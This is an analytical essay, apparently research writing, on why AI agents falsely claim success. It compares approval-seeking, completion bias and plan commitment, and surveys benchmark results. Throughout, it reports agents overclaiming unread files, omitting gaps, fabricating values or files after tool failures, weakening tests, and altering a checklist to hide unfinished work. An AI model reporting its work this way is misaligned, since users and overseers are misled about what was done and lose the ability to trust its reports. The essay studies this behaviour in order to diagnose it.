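# Why AI agents claim success too early: separating approval-seeking, rewarded completion and commitment to a plan

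## What overclaiming is and what the three explanations say

An AI agent overclaims when it tells its user it did something that its own records show it did not do. Agents are language models that carry out long jobs on their own, such as reviewing a codebase or searching an archive, and then describe the result in a short closing message. Users often read little else, so a false message can do damage. Overclaiming is also puzzling, because the evidence against the claim is usually in the text the agent is working from.

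There are three competing explanations for why an agent falsely claims success. The agent may be writing what its reader would like to hear. Training may have rewarded work that looked finished, so the agent now presents its work as finished whether or not it is. Or the agent may have written a plan at the start, and its final message reports what it planned instead of what it did. All three predict the same false claim, so we can't tell which one applies by reading the claim more closely.

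### How an agent works

An agent consists of a language model and some ordinary software around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, calls this software "scaffolding": it connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a computer interface. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how the parts interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

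1. The software puts together a prompt, which holds the user's task, standing instructions and a list of available tools.
2. The model takes in the prompt and generates either a request to use a tool or a message to the user.
3. If the model requested a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again.
4. When the model produces a message and requests no tool, the loop stops and the user takes over.

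The agent's *transcript* is the growing record of messages, tool calls and tool results, and its *final report* is the message that ends the loop. The model generates this report as it does everything else, by continuing the text so far. The loop Bolin describes has no step that checks the report against the tool calls.

Codex has a built-in tool just for writing and updating a plan. Each time it calls the model, Codex sends the whole previous prompt with the new items added at the end, so a plan written in the first minute is normally still in the input when the model writes its last message. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so on very long jobs Codex replaces the transcript with a shorter version, which may leave out some details of what the agent opened and what it skipped.

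### How training shapes an agent

A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text and other data in pretraining. Developers then refine it in post-training, which for agents usually starts with imitation. They collect runs in which the job was done well, often by a stronger model, and train the model to reproduce them, including the files opened, the commands run and the closing message. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), a system for training agents on simulated work tasks, filters its runs before the model learns from them.

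Human preferences can supply a further training signal. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI researchers asked people to compare answers from their models. They trained a separate "reward model" to predict which answer people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This score measures what people liked when they read the answer, so if they could not check a statement, the score cannot reflect whether it was true.

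Much of an agent's reward now comes from the outcome of a task, as scored by a *grader*, which may be a person, a program or another model. Software tests can grade code. Documents and spreadsheets are harder to grade, so developers often use a model for them. *Agent-R²* (2026) trains a small model on expert runs, then has a second model score the finished deliverable against a rubric. By design, it has no penalty for failed tool calls along the way. *Cowork-Gym* combines code checks with a model's judgment, and a zero on either gives a zero overall.

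What happens to that score matters for everything that follows. In *QUEST* (2026), which trains research agents, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets one number, R, for its full response. The training procedure converts the number into an "advantage" by comparing it with the scores of the other attempts. In the usual form of this calculation,

A = (R − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

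*QUEST* assigns the same reward to every part of an attempt. Training makes an attempt's steps more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In a successful attempt, training therefore reinforces a false closing sentence as much as a careful search.

### Overclaims and omissions

Suppose a user asks an agent to review all 40 files of a small program for security flaws. The agent writes a plan to read all 40. It opens 25, stops, and reports, "I reviewed all 40 files and found three problems." The three problems may be real, but the claim that it reviewed all 40 files is false.

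This is an *overclaim*. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), who built the OverclaimBench suite of file-review tasks, define it as a final response that asserts an action or a level of completion contradicted by evidence in the agent's own context. Applying this definition doesn't require guessing the agent's intent or judging whether the work turned out well. The definition also covers honest mistakes, such as when an agent loses track of which files it opened.

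If the agent did the same work but closed with "I reviewed the program and found three problems", the message would contain no false count, but it would be an *omission* because it leaves the 15 unread files unmentioned. "I read 25 of the 40 files and have not opened the rest" is an admission and misleads nobody. Smyth and colleagues group overclaims and omissions on incomplete work together as *misleading*, which is sensible because the difference between them can be small. In one of their runs, an agent had to check 221 files of a payments service and wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but compiling a file does not show the model its contents, and the agent had never opened 85 of them. The message was classed as an omission, though a hurried reader would believe much the same thing as after an overclaim.

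Overclaiming differs from "false success", which *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies. False success is a mismatch between an agent's claim of completion and the actual state of the system it was working on, which may differ from what the transcript shows. If a refund tool wrongly returns "done" and the agent passes that on, the result is false success without an overclaim. The reverse can also happen. If the 15 files that the 40-file agent left unread happen to contain no flaws, its list of problems is complete, but its claim to have read those files is still false.

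### Stopping early and misreporting the stop

In the example, the agent stops reading after file 25 and then writes that it read all 40. The phrase "claiming success too early" covers both errors, but they can have different causes, and fixing one may not fix the other.

An agent can stop early simply because it misjudges whether it has seen enough. *DoGBench* (2026), a study of agents that write software documentation, suggests that this judgment is a difficult skill, and cites earlier work in which search agents answered before gathering sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs. Length limits may matter too. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt noticed that the model Claude Opus 4.5 would often finish just before its context window ran out. This concerned him less than the model's failure to mention the parts it had skipped, which he classes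 as "apparent-success-seeking".

Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026), in *BABA-Bench*, counted the two events separately. Their agents handled simulated cases for patients, dealing with insurers, clinics and suppliers. Of 1,053 runs that missed at least one required outcome, 744 ended because the agent closed the case with work still open; only 219 reached the limit on actions. Reviewers who could not see the grades then labelled the closing summaries. They found 717 that clearly claimed completion, and 233 of those came from incomplete runs. That is a lot of false claims, but it is only about 22% of the incomplete runs, so an agent that stops short does not automatically announce that it is done. (The labels are somewhat soft, as the first two reviewers agreed only moderately, and the yardstick was the state of the case, which makes these counts of false success.)

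Agents also don't always disclose more when they have missed more. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) asked agents to find every matching document in large collections. In 184 of 200 runs with Codex, the final message never acknowledged that the search was not exhaustive. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, admitted in 72 of 100 runs that its results might be incomplete and conceded some limitation in 27 more. Yet Opus found about 82% of the target documents, compared with 63–70% for the Codex agents. Both the models and the software around them differed, so these results can't show which made the difference.

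Agents sometimes misreport their work even when they have the information to report it correctly. When Greenblatt asked an agent whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered immediately that it had not. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes cases where the log contains a line such as "No results found!" but the agent still gives a confident answer. This narrows what needs explaining from the whole failure to the false report, such as why an agent that stopped after opening 25 files reports 40.

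### Three explanations of one report

*Approval-seeking* means shaping a report to please its reader. On this account, the agent writes 40 because the user hoped for a complete review. Many researchers would call this sycophancy, but *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) cites a survey in which experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem and disagreed substantially about which behaviours count. The 40-file report isn't sycophantic in the narrow sense of echoing an opinion the user has voiced, since the user voiced none, but approval-seeking is sycophancy in a broader sense. If this explanation is right, the claim should disappear when the transcript still shows 25 files opened but it is clear that the reader welcomes an exact account of what remains unread and dislikes blanket assurances.

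*Completion bias* is a tendency to present tasks as finished, learned in training that rewarded finished-looking work. The agent need not take a reader into account. It writes 40 because reports of that shape earned high scores, much as a clerk might stamp "checked" on every form out of routine. One way to test this explanation is to retrain the same model from an earlier stage with a grader that compares the report with the transcript and scores an admitted gap above a false claim. If completion bias fully explains the overclaim, this retraining should remove it, while giving the original model a different reader should make little difference.

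*Plan commitment* means that the agent's earlier plan influences its final report. The report continues a transcript that contains the line "read all 40 files", so it describes the plan as carried out. Deleting only the plan, while keeping every file the agent opened and every result, would test this explanation. If it is right, the agent should then report that it read 25 files.

These explanations can all be true of the same case, just as driving lessons, the habit they produced and a red light can all explain why a driver brakes. Reward is like the lessons because it acted during training, which ended before the agent started on the 40 files. Approval-seeking and completion bias are like the habit. They are dispositions that training may have left in the model, and the agent brings them to every task. A plan is like the light because it acts as a trigger in this particular transcript.

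Reward could therefore produce approval-seeking. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a direct route, in which human raters tend to prefer confident, task-completing responses to hedged ones and the reward model learns that preference. There may also be an indirect route. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* argues that sycophancy can arise even if nobody rewards agreement, because people check a report less when it confirms what they expected, such as "All 40 files reviewed". If either route operates, "training rewarded it" and "it is pleasing the reader" are both true of the same report.

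A model's commitment to a plan presumably comes from training too. In a well-chosen set of expert runs, the closing message mostly matches the plan because the expert did the work. A model trained on those runs could learn to match its closing message to the plan even when it hasn't done the work. Saying that training caused the overclaim therefore does little to separate the explanations. It is more useful to ask whether the trained model now responds to the reader, the plan, or neither.

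### What "cause" means here

A factor counts as a cause of an agent's report if changing that factor, and nothing else, would have changed the report. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) apply this standard to *reward-seeking*, behaviour guided by beliefs about what the grader rewards. They ask whether a model would have acted differently if it had held different beliefs about its grader. They prefer this to reading the model's written reasoning, because a model can act on such a belief without mentioning it. They also point out that a model can reliably do what earns reward without any internal representation of reward. Completion bias may work this way, so evidence for it is not by itself evidence that the agent is acting on beliefs about its grader.

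Agents do not write the same report every time, so the comparison has to be between rates. For the plan it is

effect of the plan = P(overclaim, with the plan) − P(overclaim, same transcript without the plan).

To use invented figures, the 40-file agent might be restarted many times just before its final report and overclaim in 60% of cases with the plan and 20% without it. The plan would then account for 40 percentage points, and something else would have to account for the remaining 20.

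*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examines agents whose tools fail to return a value. Depending on the prompt, the agents made up a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut this dishonesty by an order of magnitude. By the standard above, the lack of such a sentence was a cause. But the result does not show which disposition led the agents to make things up, and the same problem arises with the 40 files. An instruction to list every unopened file might well remove the overclaim whether it came from approval-seeking, completion bias or commitment to the plan. A change helps us tell the explanations apart only if they predict different effects.

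Changing one factor at a time can also hide a real cause. Suppose the plan and approval-seeking are each enough on their own to produce the claim. The agent will then still claim success if an experimenter deletes only the plan or changes only the reader. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that neither factor was a cause, and would find the mistake only by removing both together.

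## How often agents overclaim, and what the counts leave open

Published rates of misreporting by agents range from below 2% to above 80%. Much of the spread comes from studies counting different things and dividing by different totals. The counts can still help find a cause, because they show when agents misreport and when they don't.

### Long reviews that agents could have finished

OverclaimBench, the test suite built by Smyth and colleagues, consists of ordinary review jobs with working tools and no missing files. Three of its five scenarios involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of a cloud configuration (100 files) and a go/no-go release check of a payments service (221 files). The other two involve text: vetting 240 mathematical proofs and turning a software team's backlog of 519 documents into a work plan. The agent is asked to write a short brief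 and explain how it scoped its review. Nothing in the prompts pressures it to claim success.

Smyth and colleagues tested 12 models. The eight proprietary models ran in their vendors' own software, such as Claude Code or Codex, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code scenarios, for a total of 1,140 runs.

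A program first worked out from the tool results which files had reached the agent. It counted a file as "touched" if those results contained at least one line unique to that file, so a filename alone did not count. For the incomplete runs, a judge model (Claude Opus 4.8) then received the agent's final message, any report it had saved, and the list of touched and untouched files. The judge only had to decide what the agent had claimed, because the program had already established what it had done. When the researchers repeated each verdict eight times, all eight agreed in 91.1% of cases, and most of the disagreements were between overclaim and omission.

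| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files touched | 366 | 32.1% | – |
| Overclaim | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |
| Omission | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Admission | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |

67.9% of runs were incomplete, and 80.4% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full.

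All 12 models misled in more than half of their incomplete runs, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Their ranking depends on the kind of misleading report counted. Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate of overclaims, at 9.8% of its incomplete runs, but in another 65.9% it did not mention the gap.

A stricter rule than the one-line rule would find more overclaims. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% saw less than half of the lines. One GPT-5.6-sol run saw 57% of the text of the proofs and reported reading all 240, and the table still lists it as complete. But Smyth and colleagues made the file collections large and deeply nested partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the scenarios mostly against Claude Opus. The rates describe demanding reviews, and the researchers warn against applying them to agent work in general.

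The false claims also concealed real failures. Each scenario contained between one and four planted defects, such as a service that stored full card numbers. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while agents that overclaimed missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted a gap gave their users a warning but missed the most defects, 76.8%, partly because admissions were common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot.

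Some agents hand parts of a job to subagents, which do a piece of the work and send back a summary. Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of this in a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the other half. Their percentages work out to these counts:

| | Subagents forbidden (600 runs) | Subagents required (600 runs) |
|---|---|---|
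| Incomplete | 342 | 195 |
| Overclaim | 207 | 98 |
| Omission | 69 | 85 |
| Admission | 66 | 12 |

With subagents, misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs but rose from 80.7% to 93.8% of incomplete runs. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. However, the two groups of incomplete runs are not comparable. Subagents may have finished many of the reviews that agents would otherwise have admitted were incomplete. If so, the higher share does not mean that delegation made agents less candid.

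### Tasks that agents could not finish

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* covers the opposite situation, in which the work is impossible. Its 200 tasks involve a disabled tool, a file that lacks the answer, or a document that doesn't exist. When agents could not open the file they needed, the 11 models answered without mentioning the failure in an average of 62.5% of runs. When the file opened but did not contain the answer, the average was 76.4%. When the task required downloading a nonexistent document, agents did not mention the failure in 60.7% of runs, and in 45% they wrote a file themselves without disclosing that it was invented.

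The rate of unreported failures depended heavily on the details of the request. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. Removing that requirement cut the rate from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model, and from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2. Telling agents not to guess and to report anything unusual lowered GLM-4.5's rate from 77.5% to 30%. Part of the original rate may therefore reflect answer formats that left no obvious place to admit a failure, but much of it remained even when agents could easily have reported one.

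Training models to admit failure has not eliminated overclaiming. Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI tried to reduce its o3 model's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions. Its later model GPT-5, which has safeguards against deception, always disclosed the problem when a document it had to download did not exist, but it did not disclose 62.5% of the files it could not open. The newer GPT-5.6 models misled in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs.

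In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani measured how often failed runs ended in a claim of success. In the larger of his two collections, 1,730 of 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations failed, and 616 of those failures (35.6%) were false successes. The rate was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail tasks, but only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of the system. This would fit the idea that agents claim success less often when someone can check, but Advani treats it only as a hypothesis because it rests on one domain and 15 cases.

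His second collection comes from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, shopping and music apps. The agents wrote "success" or "fail" to a database when they finished, so nobody had to interpret their prose. They wrote "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs that had a verdict. This share fell from 88.2% on the easiest tasks to 70.1% on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made about 23 calls to the apps on average, compared with 37 for those that reported failure, which suggests that they stopped after a brief look.

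This seems to conflict with Smyth and colleagues' suggestion that false claims become more likely as real completion takes more effort. But the two may be compatible, because Advani's percentages are shares of failures. Agents presumably fail less often on easy tasks, so they could still make more false claims per attempt on hard ones. The AppWorld runs also come from much older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

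### Real coding sessions

Two studies of SWE-chat, a public collection of logged sessions between developers and coding agents, reported very different numbers. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled sessions at random, took one report from each, and checked its claims against the preceding record. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence.

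They also classified a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded. Most (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". Only 13 claims (3.8%) misstated whether or when an action had happened, or what it had changed, which is the category closest to "I reviewed all 40 files". Such claims may be more common than this figure suggests, because the sample contains only what users noticed, and users notice a bug that comes back more easily than a file that nobody opened.

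The research lab Transluce used a much stricter threshold. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a search through 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from the lab's own work, for agents overselling their success or weakening the checks on their work. Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own. Severe weakening of checks appeared in 1.9% and 0.0%, respectively.

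Overselling counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In the judge model's instructions, one example of flagrant overselling is an agent that notes in its reasoning that a claim is false but makes the claim in its message anyway. An example of serious consequences is a false report that allows untested code to reach a live service. Honest mistakes and cases where the transcript is unclear do not count as severe.

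### Why the rates differ so much

| Source | What counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Overclaim or omission | Incomplete runs | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Overclaim or omission | All runs | 54.6% |
| *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* | Failure or switch of source not mentioned | Runs of impossible tasks | 54–76%, by task type |
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | False claim of success (customer service) | Failed runs | 35.6% |
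| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | False claim of success (customer service) | All runs | 6.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | Any false or unsupported claim | Sampled reports | 37.2% |
| Zhang | Severe overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |

The choice of denominator alone can change a rate several-fold. Advani's customer-service figure drops from 35.6% to 6.2% when the denominator includes successful runs. His AppWorld figure would also fall considerably if it included the 3,120 runs that ended without a verdict. The rate per failure is the better guide to whether an agent admits failure, but a user who wants to know how often a report will mislead needs the rate per run.

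Overclaiming also depends on the type of task. OverclaimBench uses long, tedious tasks where a claim is easy to make and laborious to check. Greenblatt, in the essay for Redwood Research, says misreporting is probably more common and more visible in his own work because he uses agents heavily on tasks that are very difficult or hard to check. Transluce's results suggest that the setting can matter a lot. The same judge, with the same instructions, found severe overselling 18 times as often in one set of sessions as in the other. The two sets differed in their users, tasks and models, so nobody can say which of these was responsible.

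The gap between 37.2% and 1.8% in SWE-chat is probably due mostly to the severity threshold. Yang and colleagues counted a wrong tally of to-do items, which Transluce would count only with evidence that the agent knew better, made the figure up, or did serious damage. The studies also used different samples, and Yang and colleagues assessed single reports while Transluce assessed whole sessions, so the ratio of the two figures does not measure what share of false claims are severe.

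Counts also vary with the judge. Advani asked five models to tell false successes from real ones. He scored them by AUROC, roughly the chance that a judge finds a random false success more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65, and the judges rated runs with confident closing language more favourably whether or not the work had succeeded. Yang and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find any unfaithful claims, and it caught 59.7% of those that human annotators had marked. A detector built on the same model, with guidance on what to look for, caught 87%. A study that relies on a loosely instructed judge may therefore miss many unfaithful claims. Transluce's procedure also tended to produce low counts, because a second model argued against each severe verdict and the judge struggled to spot omissions. OverclaimBench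 avoids much of this difficulty by telling its judge which files the agent never opened.

### Explanations that need none of the three causes

An agent may simply be mistaken about its own work. In one of the sessions that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent filtered the output of a code checker to a line stating that it had checked 236 files, and reported "All clean". The line showed that the check had run, but not that the code had passed. Unclear signals from tools make such errors more likely. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* found that agents report a failure honestly when their input states it explicitly, and that most invented values appear when agents have to infer the failure. Agents may also misread material as what they expected to find. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof, in the runs where it approved the proof it restated the flawed step in its correct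 form, as though it had read the standard argument rather than the one in the file.

If a false report is an honest error, the transcript should contain something that could mislead a careful reader, such as a truncated file listing, and the mistake should appear in the agent's working notes before the final report. Some false reports fail this test. In one of Transluce's examples, the agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user that the integration tests had been converted. In another, a tool for questioning the user returned 16 empty answers. Although these contained nothing to misread, the agent recorded a specific decision by the user for each one.

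A second possibility is lost context: the agent's software could drop the list of opened files when it shortens a long transcript. If so, the record should contain a shortened transcript, made between the work and the report, that omits the list or gets it wrong. If the correct list was still in the model's input when it wrote the report, this explanation is wrong.

Smyth and colleagues checked whether each scenario's files would fit in the proprietary models' context windows. The security audit's files filled only 3.5% of the smallest window, so lost context is an unlikely explanation for the run in which Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files but reported reading the full source. Lost context is more plausible in the proof review, whose files filled 76% of the smallest window before the agent wrote anything. Smyth and colleagues could not rule out an effect of context limits for the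 four open-weight models.

The false statement may also come from a subagent. If a subagent reports that it has read its 50 files when it has read 30, the main agent can pass the error on in good faith. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model can relay subagents' claims "without verifying them". Evidence of this would be a subagent's message that already contains the false claim and a log of its tool calls that contradicts it. If the subagent's message was accurate or cautious, the main agent added the error. Yang and colleagues describe such a case, in which a delegated assessment of an audio bug suggested that one component *might* be losing the sound and the final report stated this as fact. Subagents can't be the general explanation, because agents still overclaimed 207 times in the 600 runs that forbade subagents.

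Finally, every summary leaves things out. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*. They wrote 4,799 questions about what happened during 37 coding tasks, including failed attempts, workarounds and remaining risks. A model answered 92.7% correctly when given the full record, but 52.0% when given only the agent's reports. For 30 successful repairs, where there was no failed fix to hide, the difference was still 34.8 percentage points. The agents themselves answered 93.6% correctly when questioned from a copy of the session frozen at the same point, so they could still recover the information, at least when asked.

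Compression is therefore a serious rival explanation for omissions. If it were the cause, reports would drop good and bad news of similar importance about equally often. A report that mentions every test that passed and none that failed is selective, however short it is. Brevity can't account for the whole difference, since Xu and colleagues found that rewriting reports at the same length, with access to the full record, recovered about eight percentage points. In OverclaimBench, the prompt asked for the scope of the review, so an omission there leaves out something the user requested.

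Compression explains overclaims much less well. In one OverclaimBench run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, a statement hardly longer than a false claim to have read them all.

### What any explanation has to fit

An explanation of overclaiming also has to account for why agents are sometimes candid. In the release check, one Claude Opus 5 run opened 175 of the 221 files and told the user it had read all of them, "not a sample". Another opened 167 and said it had read about 100 in full and searched the rest for particular problems. Both runs used the same model, task and prompt, and opened nearly the same number of files. If the model has a fixed habit of claiming completion, something that varies between runs must sometimes override it, possibly an early plan or chance.

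False claims were about as common after very shallow reviews as after almost complete ones, so agents don't overclaim only when they are nearly done. They also make these claims to users who have voiced no opinion and applied no pressure. If agents are seeking approval, they must be assuming what the user wants. Small changes in the situation, such as a required answer format, an explicit error message or an added instruction, strongly affect what agents report. A learned habit could still be the cause, but only if such cues can weaken it.

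None of these patterns distinguishes between the three explanations, and a larger count would not either. Measuring the effect of a plan, a reader or a reward also requires the overclaiming rate without that factor, which OverclaimBench does not provide. In every run, a user had asked for a complete review, and the model's training may have favoured finished-looking work. In many runs, the agent had presumably also planned to read everything. Approval-seeking, completion bias or plan commitment could each have caused all the overclaims behind the 52.8% figure, or each could have caused some. Smyth and colleagues experimentally varied only the use of subagents, which changes how much of the work gets done but not the reader, the training or the agent's freedom to plan.

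## How seeking approval could produce overclaims

An agent could learn to please its readers with false reports even if nobody intended it to. During training, people choose between answers they can't fully check, and the model learns to write the kind of answer they choose. It is less clear whether a model trained this way learns something about its readers or only learns to use reassuring phrases.

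### From a rater's choice to a false report

Suppose an agent in training attempts the 40-file review twice. Both times it opens 25 files and finds the same three problems. One attempt ends with "I reviewed all 40 files and found three problems", and the other with "I found three problems in the 25 files I read, and I have not opened the other 15." A rater who sees the two messages but not the tool calls has to pick the better one. The rater could reasonably choose the false message because it describes more work.

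A reward model then learns to predict such choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and in the usual formula the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If raters pick the false message in 80% of these comparisons (an invented figure, like the others in this example), the formula fits when that message scores about 1.4 points higher than the other. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write messages that score well. The raters did not knowingly reward lying, because they could not check the claim.

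Having raters check some of the reports may not fix this. If they check a share c of the comparisons, choose the honest message whenever they check, and otherwise choose as before, the false message wins 0.8 × (1 − c) of the time. That is more than half unless they check at least 37.5% of comparisons. They would actually need to check more than that, because some claims to have read all 40 files are true. A reward model that sees only the message must score the claim the same whether it is true or false, so every confirmed claim also raises the score of the false ones. If half of the claims are true, and raters always prefer a review they have confirmed is complete, the claim wins 0.8 − 0.3c of the time. Even if raters checked every comparison, the claim would still tie with the honest message. More careful raters are therefore not enough, and the reward model also needs evidence of what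 the agent did.

Research supports parts of this account. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that sycophancy was common in models trained on human feedback, partly because human judgments rewarded it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang and colleagues, 2024), as summarised by Smyth and colleagues, found that training on feedback from raters with only partial information can inflate their impression of how well the model did. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) found that training on human feedback can make models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. Smyth and colleagues also cite evidence that an assertive tone makes answers seem more factual to raters than they are.

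Lang's case is the closest to overclaiming, because the rater of the 40-file review also has only a partial view. But all of this work predates today's agents, which get much of their reward from programs and model graders. Smyth and colleagues suggest that raters may give a lower score to a report that discloses a gap than to one that claims completeness, so training would penalise disclosure. They did not test whether this causes overclaiming.

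The timing of the judgment also matters, because a rater who compares two messages side by side scores them right after reading them, before a false claim of success has caused any trouble. In the coding sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, users who challenged a false claim had further exchanges with the agent and remained dissatisfied. Feedback collected a week later might favour the honest message.

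A model rewarded for claiming completion has not necessarily learned to seek approval, because it could learn to make that claim in at least two ways. It could learn that readers like to hear that a job is finished, and write what it expects its reader to like. Or it could learn to end every job with a claim of completion, which would be completion bias. If all raters like finished work, both habits get the same reward. The rewards differ only if raters want different things and the prompt gives some clue to what each wants. For example, a release manager may want a go-ahead, while an auditor marks down any assurance without evidence. In that case, a model that adapts to its reader gets more reward than one that always claims completion.

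A model rewarded for agreeing with users' opinions has to adapt its answers to each user, because what counts as agreeing depends on what the user has said. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes how labellers' preference for agreeable and validating answers leads the reward model to equate user satisfaction with agreement. Preference training therefore probably teaches models to adapt to the person they are answering, but this doesn't show that they also do so when they describe their own work.

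### Sycophancy in agents that use tools

Recent studies have moved from single answers to longer interactions. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models more turns, more feedback and more chances to revise. Sycophancy rose, and under false pressure accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 percentage points. The effect appeared in models from several organisations, with and without explicit reasoning. However, the study did not test models inside working agent frameworks, which limits what it can tell us about overclaims. An agent reviewing 40 files also goes through many turns, but nearly all of its feedback comes from tools rather than from a person whose opinion it might defer to.

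*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines what agents do under pressure as well as what they write. Its benchmark, CAVE-Bench, presents agents with false accusations of error and scores the actions they take in response, including any harm to the files they were working on. Agents can damage correct work while trying to fix an error that doesn't exist.

An agent that concedes a failure it didn't have when a user accuses it is doing almost the reverse of overclaiming. A fixed habit of presenting work as finished would lead an agent to defend its work, so an agent that both overclaims and makes false concessions looks more like one that gives each reader what that reader seems to want. But the agent may be giving reasonable weight to the user's word, since users often know things it doesn't. Completion bias could also affect only closing messages and have no influence once the user objects.

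The same paper cites work showing that a model can detect that a user's claim is false and still agree with it. Overclaims are similar in that the evidence against them is usually in the agent's input. Sycophancy may therefore override information that a model has already processed correctly.

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) found behavior closer to a false report of work. Models that had learned to be sycophantic went on to alter a checklist to hide that they had not completed a task. Sycophancy would have to spread in this way for approval-seeking to explain overclaims. But these models had learned sycophancy because training rewarded it, so they may have learned more generally to do whatever scores well, rather than to please a particular reader.

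### The objection that nobody stated a view

Smyth and colleagues distinguish overclaiming from sycophancy because sycophancy echoes a view the user has expressed, and their prompts express none. This definition of sycophancy is common. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, for example, defines sycophancy in agents as conforming to a user's stated beliefs, biases or preferences. Its examples include an agent that builds a user's flawed reasoning into its plan and one that filters tool results to show only what fits the user's opinion.

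Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, make the definition exact. Let c be the user's claim, y the model's answer and y* the correct answer. Sycophantic agreement occurs when

y = c and c ≠ y*,

and they count it only if the model gives y* when asked neutrally, so that ignorance doesn't pass for deference. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, that is sycophantic agreement. In OverclaimBench there is no c, so on this definition an overclaim there can't be sycophantic.

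People can hope for a particular answer without stating an opinion. Someone who asks for a security review before a release would like to hear that it is complete. The definition of sycophancy as agreement was also never meant to be exhaustive. Vennemeyer and colleagues count exaggerated praise of the user as sycophancy whether or not the user's claim is correct, and they list emotional validation and accepting a user's framing as other forms. Pleasing a user with good news about one's own work would fit this broader definition.

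I find this reply convincing as far as the word goes, but it comes at a price.

Most of the evidence that preference training produces sycophancy concerns agreement. That evidence doesn't settle whether the training also produces falsely good news, because different kinds of sycophancy need not occur together. Vennemeyer and colleagues could turn agreement and praise up or down separately inside a model. A model that rarely echoes false opinions might still flatter its readers with false reports, or the reverse.

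### What the broader definition has to predict

A broad definition of approval-seeking can explain opposite behaviours. Suppose an agent has read 25 of 40 files. If it claims to have read all 40, it can be described as pleasing a reader who wanted a complete review, and if it admits to 25, as pleasing a reader who values candour. To make the explanation testable, its defenders have to say in advance what the agent will report to a given reader.

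*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) offers a useful template. It asks two things of a model that is not sycophantic. The model's answers should stay the same when an authority asserts a position and the evidence doesn't change:

π(answer | pressure, evidence, question) = π(answer | no pressure, evidence, question),

where π is the probability that the model gives a particular answer. Its answers should also respond to the evidence, so that a model can't pass simply by ignoring everything in front of it. A model that fails either condition counts as sycophantic.

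With overclaims, the pressure comes from the reader and the evidence is the transcript. If agents overclaim to win approval, they should overclaim more when the reader hopes for a complete review than when the reader does not, even if the transcript is the same.

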